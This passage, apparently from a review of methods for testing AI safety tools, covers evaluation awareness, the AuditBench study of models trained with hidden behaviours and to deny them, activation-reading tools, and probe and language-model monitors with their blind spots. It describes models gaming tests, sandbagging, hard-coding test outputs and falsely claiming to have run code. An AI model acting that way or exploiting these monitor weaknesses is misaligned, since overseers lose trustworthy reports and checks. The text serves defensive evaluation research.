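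Removing leaked cases from the training data may not be enough. In *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* (2026), researchers trained three open models on about 106 million tokens of text about what safety tests typically look like. The text explained, for example, that tests often contain ethical dilemmas and placeholders, but it included no test items and did not describe how a model should behave. After this training, one model, Nemotron 49B, refused 31.0% of the requests in a test of harmful tasks, up from 9.9%. A second model also scored consistently safer, while the third gave mixed results.

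The researchers could not tell whether the models were gaming the tests or had become more cautious in general. Nemotron also refused 12.3% of harmless requests instead of 4.5%, which fits real caution but could also mean that it mistook those requests for tests. The study did not include a comparison on realistic traffic, which might have shown which explanation was right. The change appeared even in responses that never mentioned a test, so testers cannot remove the problem by discarding the responses that do.

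An alignment technique could get credit for such a change if the new training data happened to include papers about testing. To guard against this, testers can train a control model on the same data without the technique. They can also measure how well a model recognises tests. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, where models worked as research assistants in a simulated AI company. Replaying real conversations makes a model less likely to recognise a test.

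Evaluation awareness already casts doubt on assessments that developers rely on. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the company's alignment assessment. METR also pointed to minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

### Public cases and sealed ones

Public cases allow anyone to repeat a result, compare a new tool with old ones and find wrong labels. They also wear out fastest, since anyone can tune on them and any model can learn them in training. Private cases last longer, but outsiders have to trust whoever holds them. A workable arrangement uses three sets:

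| Set | Who can see it | What it is for | When to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Everyone | Building and tuning tools | When tools need to handle new kinds of case |
| Public test | Everyone, but builders agree not to tune on it | Comparing published results | When tools score clearly better on it than on sealed cases |
| Sealed test | Only the testers | Deciding whether a tool passes | After a fixed number of uses, or after a leak |

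TrojAI worked in a similar way. In one image round, teams received 1,008 models for development, while the test team withheld 288 for scoring and another 288 as a second holdout. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the teams' detectors on its own computers without an internet connection and published the scores. It decided not to release the withheld models, because people might have solved the cases by hand. It also limited how often a team could submit, mainly to avoid overloading its computers. Such a limit also helps protect the sealed cases, because teams can learn a little about them from each score.

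The arrangement has drawbacks. Research software often needs its author to keep it running, but the teams had to make their detectors work without supervision. Large models are also expensive to produce in quantity. None of the three TrojAI rounds on large language models had a further holdout set, and one had only 12 public and 12 withheld models.

Testing a probe for a commercial model this way would be harder still, since the probe needs that model's activations. Either the developer must give the testers access to its model, or the testers must give the developer their sealed cases.

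If descriptions of tests can change how models behave, testers may have to keep the design of a sealed set private as well as its contents. But outsiders can't then judge whether the cases are good. One compromise is to publish the design and contents once a new set has replaced the old one.

For shared test cases to stay valid, someone has to keep making new ones, but most benchmarks are not maintained this way. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks released since 2018. The code repositories of 137 were stale, as were 96 datasets on Hugging Face. Most of the benchmarks (165) cover only English, so they cannot be used to test whether a monitor works in other languages.

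### One name, several measurements

Two tools can get the same score on metrics with the same name and still differ greatly in quality. Solanke compared how the benchmarks in the catalogue define their metrics and found that the same name can refer to different calculations. In one benchmark, a "safety score" measures whether a model keeps forbidden information secret, while in another it measures how well the model follows medical safety standards. A high refusal rate is good in benchmarks that count refusals of harmful requests but bad in those that count refusals of harmless ones.

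Definitions of "attack success rate" also vary. If 30 out of 100 attacks succeed and all 30 use the same trick, one metric gives 30%, while another counts a single successful strategy. A developer choosing a monitor could reach opposite conclusions depending on which metric they use. Solanke did not count how many of the catalogue's metrics conflict, so the size of the problem is unclear.

Combining measures can help if the formula is public. To score methods for removing trojans, TrojAI multiplied the proportional drop in attack success by the share of normal accuracy that the model kept:

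fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

For example, a method that cuts attack success from 90% to 9% and accuracy from 80% to 72% scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the model had no trojan, the first factor is set to 1, so the method loses points only for reducing accuracy. Because the formula is explicit, a developer can object that a 10% loss of accuracy matters more than it implies.

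A metric can also be clear but leave out something important about real use. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that a deployed system's behaviour depends on the model, the software and instructions around it, and the setting in which people use it. They imagine two medical assistants that a test of the model alone cannot distinguish, because both are built on the same model. One answers a question about drug interactions immediately, while the other must first ask about allergies and current medication.

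In an experiment with three leading models and 180 transcripts, an instruction to help users check the answers raised one model's score for this help to the maximum and had no effect on another's. None of the 16 benchmarks the researchers examined measured this kind of help. An alignment technique can therefore succeed on a shared test case and fail in a product with different instructions. Testers can find this out only if the case specifies the instructions and software used with the model.

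## Comparing auditing tools side by side

How well an auditing tool works also depends on its setting, especially on the investigator using it. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore gave the same investigator 12 tools, one at a time, and counted how often it found the hidden flaw with each.

### How AuditBench works

The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play a fictitious assistant named PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one copy subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and another grows more cheerful as a conversation goes on.

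Every behaviour was implanted in two ways. In transcript distillation, the model trains on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrate the behaviour. In synthetic document fine-tuning, the model trains on 40,000 invented documents that describe PRISM-4 as having the behaviour, and then starts to show it.

Many of these models readily admitted their behaviour, which would have made the audit too easy, so the researchers trained them not to confess, again in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning used sample answers with the confession edited out. KTO, the other method, also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and its models confessed less often. The 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of training against confession give 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

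The investigator is an AI agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the audited model and change that model's standing instructions, and in each comparison it gets one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses about the audited model's behaviour, and a language model checks them against the true behaviour. Each tool's score is based on 896 audits, 16 per model.

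Some of the tools read or change the model's activations, while the others only change how the agent prompts the model. Three of the prompting tools also come in a "scaffolded" version, in which a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts, runs them all and gives the agent the results.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion (the model continues raw text) | 58.0% |
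| Scaffolded user sampling (the model writes the user's messages) | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling (the model continues an answer that someone else began) | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri (records of 50 conversations from an automated search for misbehaviour) | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering (activations adjusted towards honesty) | 22.3% |

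### Which tools helped

None of the tools that work with activations matched the scaffolded ones. One case shows why a developer should compare several tools at once. One model criticises AI regulation when a user asks about specific laws. In the easier of its two document-trained versions, the agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoders. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, led to 14 successes, and two of the scaffolded tools led to 15. A developer who compared only sparse autoencoders with chat would see a large improvement but wouldn't know that other tools did better.

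The overall scores also average over large differences between groups of models. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits on the two groups trained on documents. Since all four groups are the same size, its overall score of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. The tool probably does better on the document-trained models because it prompts them to produce the kind of text they were trained on. The overall score is therefore not a reliable guide for a developer looking for a flaw that arose in some other way.

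The hardest models to audit were those trained on conversations and then with KTO. In this group, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and the best one beat it by only 2.1 percentage points. With 224 audits per tool, a gap that small could easily be luck. Some of the poor results could also be luck, because the researchers compared all 12 tools with the same set of chat-only audits. If the agent did unusually well in those audits by chance, many tools would look harmful.

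The researchers' choice of development models may have contributed to this pattern. The 12 models covered only six behaviours, and all had the weaker training against confessions. Tools that work with activations raised the agent's success rate on document-trained models with this weaker training from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with KTO training, they lowered it by between three and four points.

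The comparison also did not hold total compute equal, because the 25,000-token limit covered only what the agent itself wrote and the helper model's work did not count. An agent with chat alone might have done better if it could have sent the model being audited as many prompts as the scaffolded tools did.

A tool that performs poorly on average can still be worth having. With Petri's records, the agent found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 with chat alone. But it found a tendency to withhold information from users who might harm animals in only 37 audits, compared with 60 with chat alone. An investigator who started with chat and used Petri later might have found both, although the researchers gave the agent only one extra tool at a time.

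### Why the right evidence may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool produces good evidence but does not make the investigator more successful. They give three explanations.

Agents may underuse a tool or use it badly. Scaffolded text completion reliably exposes certain behaviours in the document-trained models, but with the plain version the agent found them in only about 15% of audits, partly because in many audits it never called the tool. When the agent could choose the opening words of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway.

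Tools can also distract the agents that use them. Petri's standard scenarios mostly give a model the chance to commit serious sabotage, which has little to do with most of the behaviours in AuditBench. Agents that read its summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of these agents used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. On the easiest group of models, access to Petri lowered the success rate by 5 points, and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

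Finally, an agent can have the right evidence and not understand it. One model fakes solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. Sparse autoencoders showed that the model was representing the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. For the model that grows increasingly cheerful, Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

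The researchers also ran tests that needed fewer resources but could not detect these failures. In one, a language model that knew the hidden behaviour judged whether at least a tenth of a tool's outputs were strong evidence of it. This is much easier than an audit, in which the investigator has to think of the behaviour before recognising evidence for it.

A developer therefore has to test an auditing tool with the people or agents who will use it. One form of text completion left the agent's success rate at about 35%, while another raised it to 58%. If employees will carry out the audits, the agent's results only weakly predict theirs. The ranking of tools may also change if the developer's own agent runs on a stronger model, and Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may need less scaffolding.

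The ranking is provisional for other reasons too. The main results come from a single base model, and all the planted flaws come from narrow training that may leave unusually clear traces. Llama also has quirks that nobody planted, so the agent can report a real problem and get no credit for it.

### Newer tools on the same models

Other researchers now use AuditBench to test new tools. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on using hundreds of models with known behaviours. When attached to a new model, the add-on makes it describe what it has learned to do. With it, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of audits. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their tool, which would reduce the lead from six points to one. A developer choosing between the two would have to rerun both under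 the same conditions.

The add-on also produces many false positives. It tends to make models falsely report behaviours from its own training data, and a score that allows ten guesses hardly penalises this. Its reports mentioned sandbagging 33.0% of the time on the two sandbagging models from the game that Taylor and colleagues ran, and 15.8% of the time on AuditBench models, which do not sandbag.

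Some tests leave out the investigator. *WaXup* (2026) describes another tool for making models report their own behaviour and scores it by the share of 50 self-reports that are correct. This score measures the evidence the tool produces. The tool-to-agent gap is a reason to doubt that an investigator using the tool would do equally well.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) instead train a small, random part of a model's adjustable weights on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has a hidden form of the behaviour learns it from less training. Qwen3.6-35B, for example, sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. Training 5% of the weights brought out 64% as much of this behaviour as training all of them. For two behaviours that the model is not known to have, the figure was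 0%.

The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original model, but Kane and colleagues had selected models that displayed their behaviour clearly. An auditor also has to suspect the behaviour beforehand. The method has passed offline tests, but the researchers acknowledge that they have not compared it with simpler methods in a realistic audit.

### Natural language autoencoders

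Most tools that read activations produce output that is hard to interpret. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present a tool from Anthropic that describes activations in ordinary sentences. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The researchers train them together to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original, and they measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

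FVE = 1 − (mean squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (variance of the original activations)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. Anthropic's autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This formula does not require a description to be true or useful to an auditor, so the researchers also tested the tool in an audit. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. These habits share a cause. The model learned from documents about an invented Oxford study that the system grading it in training has certain biases, and it exploits them. An AI agent had to discover this cause. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it had the new tool but no access to the training data. It succeeded in less than 3% with chat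 alone or with chat and sparse autoencoders.

This is a clear improvement over two baselines, but the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. The researchers also had an advantage that an auditor of a new model would lack, because earlier work had located a feature for these biases just before the middle of the model, and they read activations from that layer. The output of autoencoders trained on a later layer often mentioned specific biases of the grading system, but not its biases in general.

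In one version of the test, the autoencoder added nothing to a much simpler tool, a search of the pretraining data. That data contained the invented study, and the agent often found it almost immediately by searching for "reward model" or something similar. The autoencoder did help when the agent could search all the training data, because the agent then spent most of its time on the later stages of training and overlooked the study.

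### Known errors in the descriptions

The descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model has just read. One wrongly stated that a text about Korean history mentioned a particular chronicle. Statements are more reliable when they concern the general theme rather than specific details, or when they recur across neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can check statements about the text against the text itself, but they cannot check claims about what the model is thinking in this way.

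The autoencoder also sometimes misses a model's suspicion that it is being tested. In a test where a model could blackmail an engineer, the autoencoder detected this suspicion less often than the model stated it in writing, apparently because the researchers applied the tool to only 50 tokens of each long response. Applying it to every token would take a lot of compute, since it writes about 500 tokens to describe each activation. The researchers consider it impractical to cover a whole transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens.

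More training may not solve these problems. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports scores on several tests during the training of autoencoders for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. All the scores rose sharply over the first 100 training steps. After that, the descriptions became less useful for identifying the period of a book or the method behind a mathematical answer, even though the rebuilt activations kept getting closer to the originals. This may be because details that help rebuild an activation crowd out those that would help an auditor.

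*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence of the same weakness. In an experiment with a similar tool, the descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes classified the same activations better.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false statements by having a language model reward true claims and penalise false ones during a short final phase of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) instead propose a tool that first reconstructs the text that led to an activation. A separate model then answers questions about this reconstruction, which an auditor can inspect.

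### Flaws that nobody planted

Most of the successes above involve planted flaws, though Qwen's false claims of having run code are an exception. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools on strange behaviour that arose on its own. Two lead authors from the natural language autoencoders paper took part, so the study was not a rival group's attempt to discredit that method.

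In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B read a piece of code and stated the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 responses. The parameter names "max" and "min" had misled the model, and when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The researchers collected many such cases and asked an AI agent to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. The agent saw the conversation and could use activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders.

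An agent given any of the three tools made no better predictions than an agent that only read the conversation. This held for two models under study and for agents from three companies. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night looking for better ways to use the tools, but it found none. The tools' output did change the agent's predictions, but it misled the agent about as often as it helped.

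Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted flaws are easier to find because they often show up as concepts unrelated to the prompt, such as a secret word, so an investigator can look for anything out of place. The cause of a natural error is usually in the prompt itself. The tools' output would include both the parameter names and the wrong range, but the investigator needs to know that one caused the other. The autoencoder's descriptions included such a link for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behaviour.

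The result has limits. Some of the changes may be impossible to predict without trying them, in which case no tool could have helped. Anyone with access to the model can also make the change and see what happens, so the test is mainly useful as a stand-in for questions that nobody can answer that way.

A common defence of such tools is that they suggest explanations for an investigator to verify by other means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, used theirs to trace unexpected answers in Russian to faulty training data. Karvonen and colleagues found that Claude Opus could guess this cause, and those in three other published examples, from a description of the behaviour alone. This is weaker evidence than their main experiment, because they already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions. But it suggests an inexpensive baseline, which is to ask a language model for its best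 guesses before crediting a tool with an idea.

### The case for practical tasks

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues that researchers should judge their methods by what people can do with them. He once hoped to understand deeply and reliably what models are thinking, but now considers the most ambitious version of that goal probably dead, according to an introduction to his interview with Robert Wiblin.

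Nanda recommends in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that researchers start from an important goal that nobody can test yet, such as stopping future models from believing they are being tested. They then choose a proxy task that they can test on current models and that should show whether they are getting closer to the goal. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* adds that they should try simple methods like prompting and probes first, and design new ones only when those fail.

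His main evidence comes from his team's work on sparse autoencoders. The team had learned little from reconstruction scores, but tests on practical tasks showed that the autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. Simpler methods worked better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. The experiments by Bazzani and Mossing support his argument, since an auditor who looked only at reconstruction would have kept training after some of the descriptions got worse.

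A commenter on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* objects that the most important discoveries rarely have a foreseeable use, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the effects of theirs. Nanda leaves room for curiosity, but after about two weeks he wants researchers to look for an objective test of their findings. The objection is serious for anyone deciding which research to fund, but it has less force for a developer choosing a tool that needs to work now.

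*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports Nanda's approach, raises a more troubling problem for developers, which is that he offers no way to notice when a proxy task has stopped tracking the real goal. Finding planted flaws may be one of these unreliable proxies, since the same kinds of tools helped so little with natural flaws. Developers can partly guard against this by using at least two proxy tasks built in different ways and distrusting any tool that beats the simple baseline on only one.

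## Comparing monitors side by side

Sheshadri and colleagues scored each auditing tool on how often it exposed a flaw in a model known to have one. A monitor has to find a few harmful exchanges among a huge number of harmless ones, so even a low rate of false alarms can make the real cases hard to find.

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that misses 10% of the harmful ones catches 90. At a false positive rate of 0.5% it also flags about 5,000 harmless exchanges, so fewer than 2% of its flags are right. At a rate of 0.05% it raises about 500 false alarms, and about 15% of its flags are right. If r is the share of exchanges that are harmful, FNR the false negative rate and FPR the false positive rate, then:

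share of flags that are right = r(1 − FNR) / [r(1 − FNR) + (1 − r)FPR]

Catching more attacks barely changes this share. If the monitor with the 0.5% rate missed 5% of attacks instead of 10%, it would catch 95 attacks, but still fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct.

### The same budget for every candidate

Comparing monitors at the thresholds their builders chose can favour the wrong one. For example, monitor A might catch 90% of attacks with a false positive rate of 0.5%, while monitor B catches 70% with a rate of 0.05%. If 100 of the million exchanges are attacks and reviewers can open 600 exchanges, they can check all of B's roughly 570 flags and find 70 attacks. Monitor A would give them about 5,090 flags, and 600 picked at random would contain only about 11 attacks. Reviewers would do better to start with A's highest scores, but A's two published rates aren't enough to calculate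 how many attacks they would find that way.

Testers need to compare monitors at the same false positive rate or the same review budget. They can run each candidate on a large sample of harmless traffic, set its threshold so that it flags no more than the budget allows, and count the attacks it catches. If the monitor blocks requests automatically, the budget is the number of harmless requests the developer is willing to block.

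*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) shows how much the threshold can matter. At its default threshold, a probe on a small Llama model caught 71.2% of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. A Llama model prompted to act as a judge caught 60.0%. But the probe also flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts, while the judge flagged 4.4%. With a higher threshold, the probe's false positive rate fell to 3.7% and it caught 59.5% of jailbreaks, so most of its lead had come from the threshold. The judge only answers yes or no, so it has no threshold to adjust, and a fair test has to set the probe's threshold to match the judge's false positive rate.

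Measuring very low false positive rates takes a lot of harmless data. If a monitor flags none of n harmless cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). A tester therefore needs about 6,000 harmless cases with no false alarms to show that the rate is below 0.05%. Distinguishing a rate of 0.05% from one of 0.1% takes tens of thousands of harmless cases.

### How Google DeepMind set up its comparison

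The most detailed public comparison of monitors is a January 2026 study by Kramár and colleagues. They tested 13 probes and three language models on requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. The language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Pro and Flash Lite, read the request and a fixed instruction to classify it. The researchers also tried eight other instructions, but none reduced both false positives and false negatives, so poor wording probably did not hold the language models back.

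Machine learning researchers normally train a classifier on one part of their data, choose a version and a threshold on a second part (the validation data), and take the final score from a third (the test data). The three parts are often random samples from the same source, which makes the test easier than real use. Kramár and colleagues made them differ on purpose:

| Kind of prompt | Training | Validation | Test |
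|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | From one Google product | From another product, no coding | From that other product, coding only |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless questions about security | Yes | No | Yes |
| Conversations of several turns, harmful and harmless | Yes | No | Yes |
| Very long prompts, harmful and harmless | No | No | Yes |
| Jailbreaks and attacks rewritten by an AI model | No | No | Yes |

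The long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers made them by placing a short request before, after or among large amounts of public computer code. They then removed 1,711 of their 2,147 long attacks because these contained requests that also appeared in the training data. A probe could otherwise have scored well by recognising requests from its training data.

Some of the test sets were small. There were 812 harmless long prompts, so a monitor that flagged none of them could still have an underlying false positive rate of almost 0.4%. The published percentages for harmless multi-turn conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that this set had only 61 conversations. A single false alarm would change a monitor's rate on that set by 1.6 percentage points.

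### What the weights imply

Kramár and colleagues ranked the monitors by the weighted average of errors that they also used to choose thresholds. With one test set of each kind, the formula is:

weighted error = (50 × FPR on ordinary traffic + 2 × FPR on security questions + 5 × FNR) / 57

Two hypothetical monitors, C and D, each flag 5% of harmless security questions. Monitor C flags 0.1% of ordinary traffic and misses 30% of attacks, so its score is (5 + 10 + 150) / 57, or 2.9%. Monitor D flags 1% of ordinary traffic and misses 10% of attacks, so its score is (50 + 10 + 50) / 57, or 1.9%, which is lower and therefore better. If a missed attack had a weight of 1 instead of 5, C would have the better score, 0.8% against 1.3%.

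The weights apply to rates, so their practical effect depends on how rare attacks are. Reducing the false positive rate on ordinary traffic by 0.1 percentage points improves the score as much as reducing the false negative rate by one percentage point. With 100 attacks in a million exchanges, the first change prevents about 1,000 false alarms and the second catches one more attack, so the formula counts one missed attack as heavily as about 1,000 false alarms. If attacks were ten times as common, it would count each missed attack as heavily as about 100 false alarms.

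The researchers originally gave missed attacks a weight of 1, but changed it because the resulting thresholds let too many attacks through. They published both rankings, which differ considerably. Gemini 2.5 Flash is first under the final weights and eighth under the original ones. A standard attention probe that missed 92.2% of long attacks came third under the original weights. A developer should choose the weights before seeing any results, based on its own traffic and the harm each type of error does, since otherwise it can pick the weights that favour the tool it already prefers.

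Applying the stated weights to the selected probe's error rates gives a weighted error of about 4.2%, but the paper lists 2.64%. The researchers must have combined the test sets in a way that the formula does not show, so small differences between the published weighted errors deserve little trust.

### How the ranking changes with the data

The table below gives results for eight of the 16 monitors. The columns for harmless prompts contain false positive rates, and those for attacks and jailbreaks contain false negative rates.

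| Monitor | Harmless short | Harmless long | Short attacks | Long attacks | Jailbreaks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 10.6% | 2.21% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 2.38% |
| Rolling attention probe, variant | 0.5% | 1.9% | 8.1% | 1.7% | 3.6% | 2.50% |
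| AlphaEvolve probe | 0.1% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 11.3% | 2.53% |
| Rolling attention probe, selected | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 2.64% |
| Standard attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 10.6% | 3.71% |

The paper states that one of the new probes outperforms all the language models, but its results table does not support this. That probe, listed in the table's fourth row, has a weighted error of 2.50%, which is lower than Flash Lite's but higher than Flash's and Pro's.

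The standard attention probe and the selected probe perform almost equally on short attacks and jailbreaks, so a developer who tested only on those would have little reason to prefer either. On long attacks, the standard probe missed 87.9% and the selected probe missed 3.0%.

The difference comes from how the probes combine the scores of individual tokens. A standard attention probe learns how much weight to give each token but still averages over the whole prompt, so it shares the weakness of the simple averaging probe. The selected probe computes a weighted average for every stretch of ten tokens and uses only the highest:

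score = the highest value, over all stretches of ten tokens, of (a₁v₁ + … + a₁₀v₁₀) / (a₁ + … + a₁₀)

Here v is a token's score and a is the weight the probe gives it. A long prompt no longer dilutes an attack, but it contains far more stretches that could score high by chance. This may be why some probes that use a maximum flagged many harmless long prompts.

The designs ranked differently again when the researchers tested them on Gemma 2, an open model, using public data sets on subjects such as ethics and news. This time the training and test data were similar, and the standard attention probe did as well as any other design. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. AUROC is a poor guide to choosing a monitor for rare attacks because it covers every threshold, including those that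 would flag half of all traffic.

The ranking of other monitors also depends on the type of attack. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, LlamaGuard caught 97.4% of harmful requests and PromptGuard 2 caught 36.7%. On jailbreaks, PromptGuard 2 caught 48.5% and LlamaGuard caught 28.9%. PromptGuard 2 also had a lower false positive rate (0.4% against 3.0%), so LlamaGuard's lead on harmful requests may be smaller than it looks. A developer therefore needs separate results for each kind of input and an estimate of how common each kind is in its own service.

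### Which differences are real

Kramár and colleagues kept the best of 100 versions of each probe design, so the winning design might have won because of a lucky starting point. To check this, they simulated the selection many times. In each round, they drew 100 trained versions of each of two designs, kept the version of each with the lowest validation error, and compared the two on the test data.

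The selected probe beat the simple averaging probe in every round and the standard attention probe in more than 99.6% of rounds. It beat the AlphaEvolve probe in 51% of rounds and its own variant in 48%. Neither of these last two differences is statistically significant, so on these results a developer has no reason to prefer one of the three on accuracy alone. The variant had a lower weighted error than the selected probe, but the researchers chose the selected probe for further experiments because its results were less uncertain. The variant also beat the standard attention probe less consistently, in a little over 91% of rounds.

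The AlphaEvolve probe had an advantage that the simulation cannot remove, because its design was selected using a score that included errors on long prompts. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best, and it tried about 2,500 probe designs. The other probes trained on short prompts were not run on long ones until the final test. The researchers retrained the winning design on the standard data and doubt that the advantage mattered much. Still, its result on long attacks is weaker evidence than a result from a design that nobody had adjusted to such prompts.

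Comparing probes with language models is harder because their error bars measure different things. A probe's error bars show how much its result might change if the researchers trained and selected it again. A language model's error bars show how much the limited number of test cases might have distorted its result, so neither set covers both sources of error.

A team building its own probe gains much more from choosing a good design than from trying many starting points. A typical version of the best design had a weighted error of 2.5%, compared with 6.4% for the averaging probe. Picking whichever of 100 starting points did best on the validation data usually lowered a design's error by only about 0.3 points.

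### Cascades

Probes and language models tend to make different mistakes. The selected probe flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions, while Flash flagged 14.1%. But the probe missed 26.3% of attacks that unfolded over several turns, and Flash missed only 13.5%. The probe is also more than 10,000 times cheaper to run. A cascade uses both, letting the probe decide the clear cases and sending the rest to the language model. With a probe score s and two thresholds, t₁ and t₂, the rule is:

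- if s ≤ t₁, treat the request as harmless
- if t₁ < s < t₂, ask the language model
- if s ≥ t₂, treat the request as harmful

If the probe sends a share d of requests to the language model, and all requests cost the same to check, the average cost is:

cost per request = cost of the probe + d × cost of the language model

To choose the thresholds, the researchers start with a system that sends every request to the language model. At each step, they reassign either the lowest-scoring or the highest-scoring requests to the probe, whichever adds less error per language model call saved. The error can fall because the probe gets some requests right that the language model gets wrong.

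Suppose that, of 100 attacks, the probe scores 4 below t₁, 66 above t₂ and 30 in between, and the language model misses 5 of those 30. The cascade then misses 9 attacks, which are these 5 and the 4 that the probe dismissed. If the language model would also have missed 8 of the other 70, it would have missed 13 on its own. But improving the language model cannot recover the 4 attacks that the probe dismissed, so testers need to score the cascade as a whole.

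In the study, the best cascade of the selected probe and Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. The paper's main text gives the share of requests sent to Flash as 8%, but an appendix gives about 3% for the same cascade. Neither figure exactly matches a cost of one fiftieth (2%) unless the requests sent to Flash were shorter than average. A developer should measure this share on its own traffic, since it determines nearly all of the cost.

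The gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving. The error bars are wide, and most of those for the cascades overlap. The researchers also used the test data to plot results at different thresholds. They see no problem with this because they varied only one parameter, but the lowest point on such a curve will probably look slightly better than it would on new data.

Cascades with Flash as the second stage did better at every cost level than those with the more expensive Pro, even though the comparison excluded the cost of Pro's reasoning. Google used the findings when it deployed probes, and Anthropic has adopted a similar arrangement in Constitutional Classifiers++.

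### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

The monitors in Google's study read only what users send. To catch a model that misbehaves on its own, a developer can also have a monitor read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers. OpenAI does this with its internal coding agents. When such a monitor fails, a test has to show whether it misread the reasoning or the reasoning didn't contain the relevant information.

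OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict a property of interest about a model's behaviour. The company built 13 evaluations, which fall into three types:

- Intervention evaluations change something in the task, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the model's behaviour.
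- Process evaluations use problems with few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs certain theorems, and check whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome-property evaluations use behaviour that testers can measure separately, such as cheating on a coding task, and check whether the monitor can predict it.

The main score is g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines as the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly leaves alone. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. One that catches 90% of positive cases with a false positive rate of 0.5% scores 0.9 × 0.995, or about 0.90. With a false positive rate of 5%, it would still score about 0.86, despite raising ten times as many false alarms. The score helps show whether the reasoning contains the information a monitor needs,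 but not whether reviewers could handle the number of flags.

Interventions need a more careful calculation, because a model may give the hinted answer without using the hint. MonitorBench, a separate benchmark from 2026, estimates how many successes the hint caused. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) gives its formula:

score = (share of successes that the monitor attributes to the hint) / (minimum share of successes that the hint caused), with a maximum of 1

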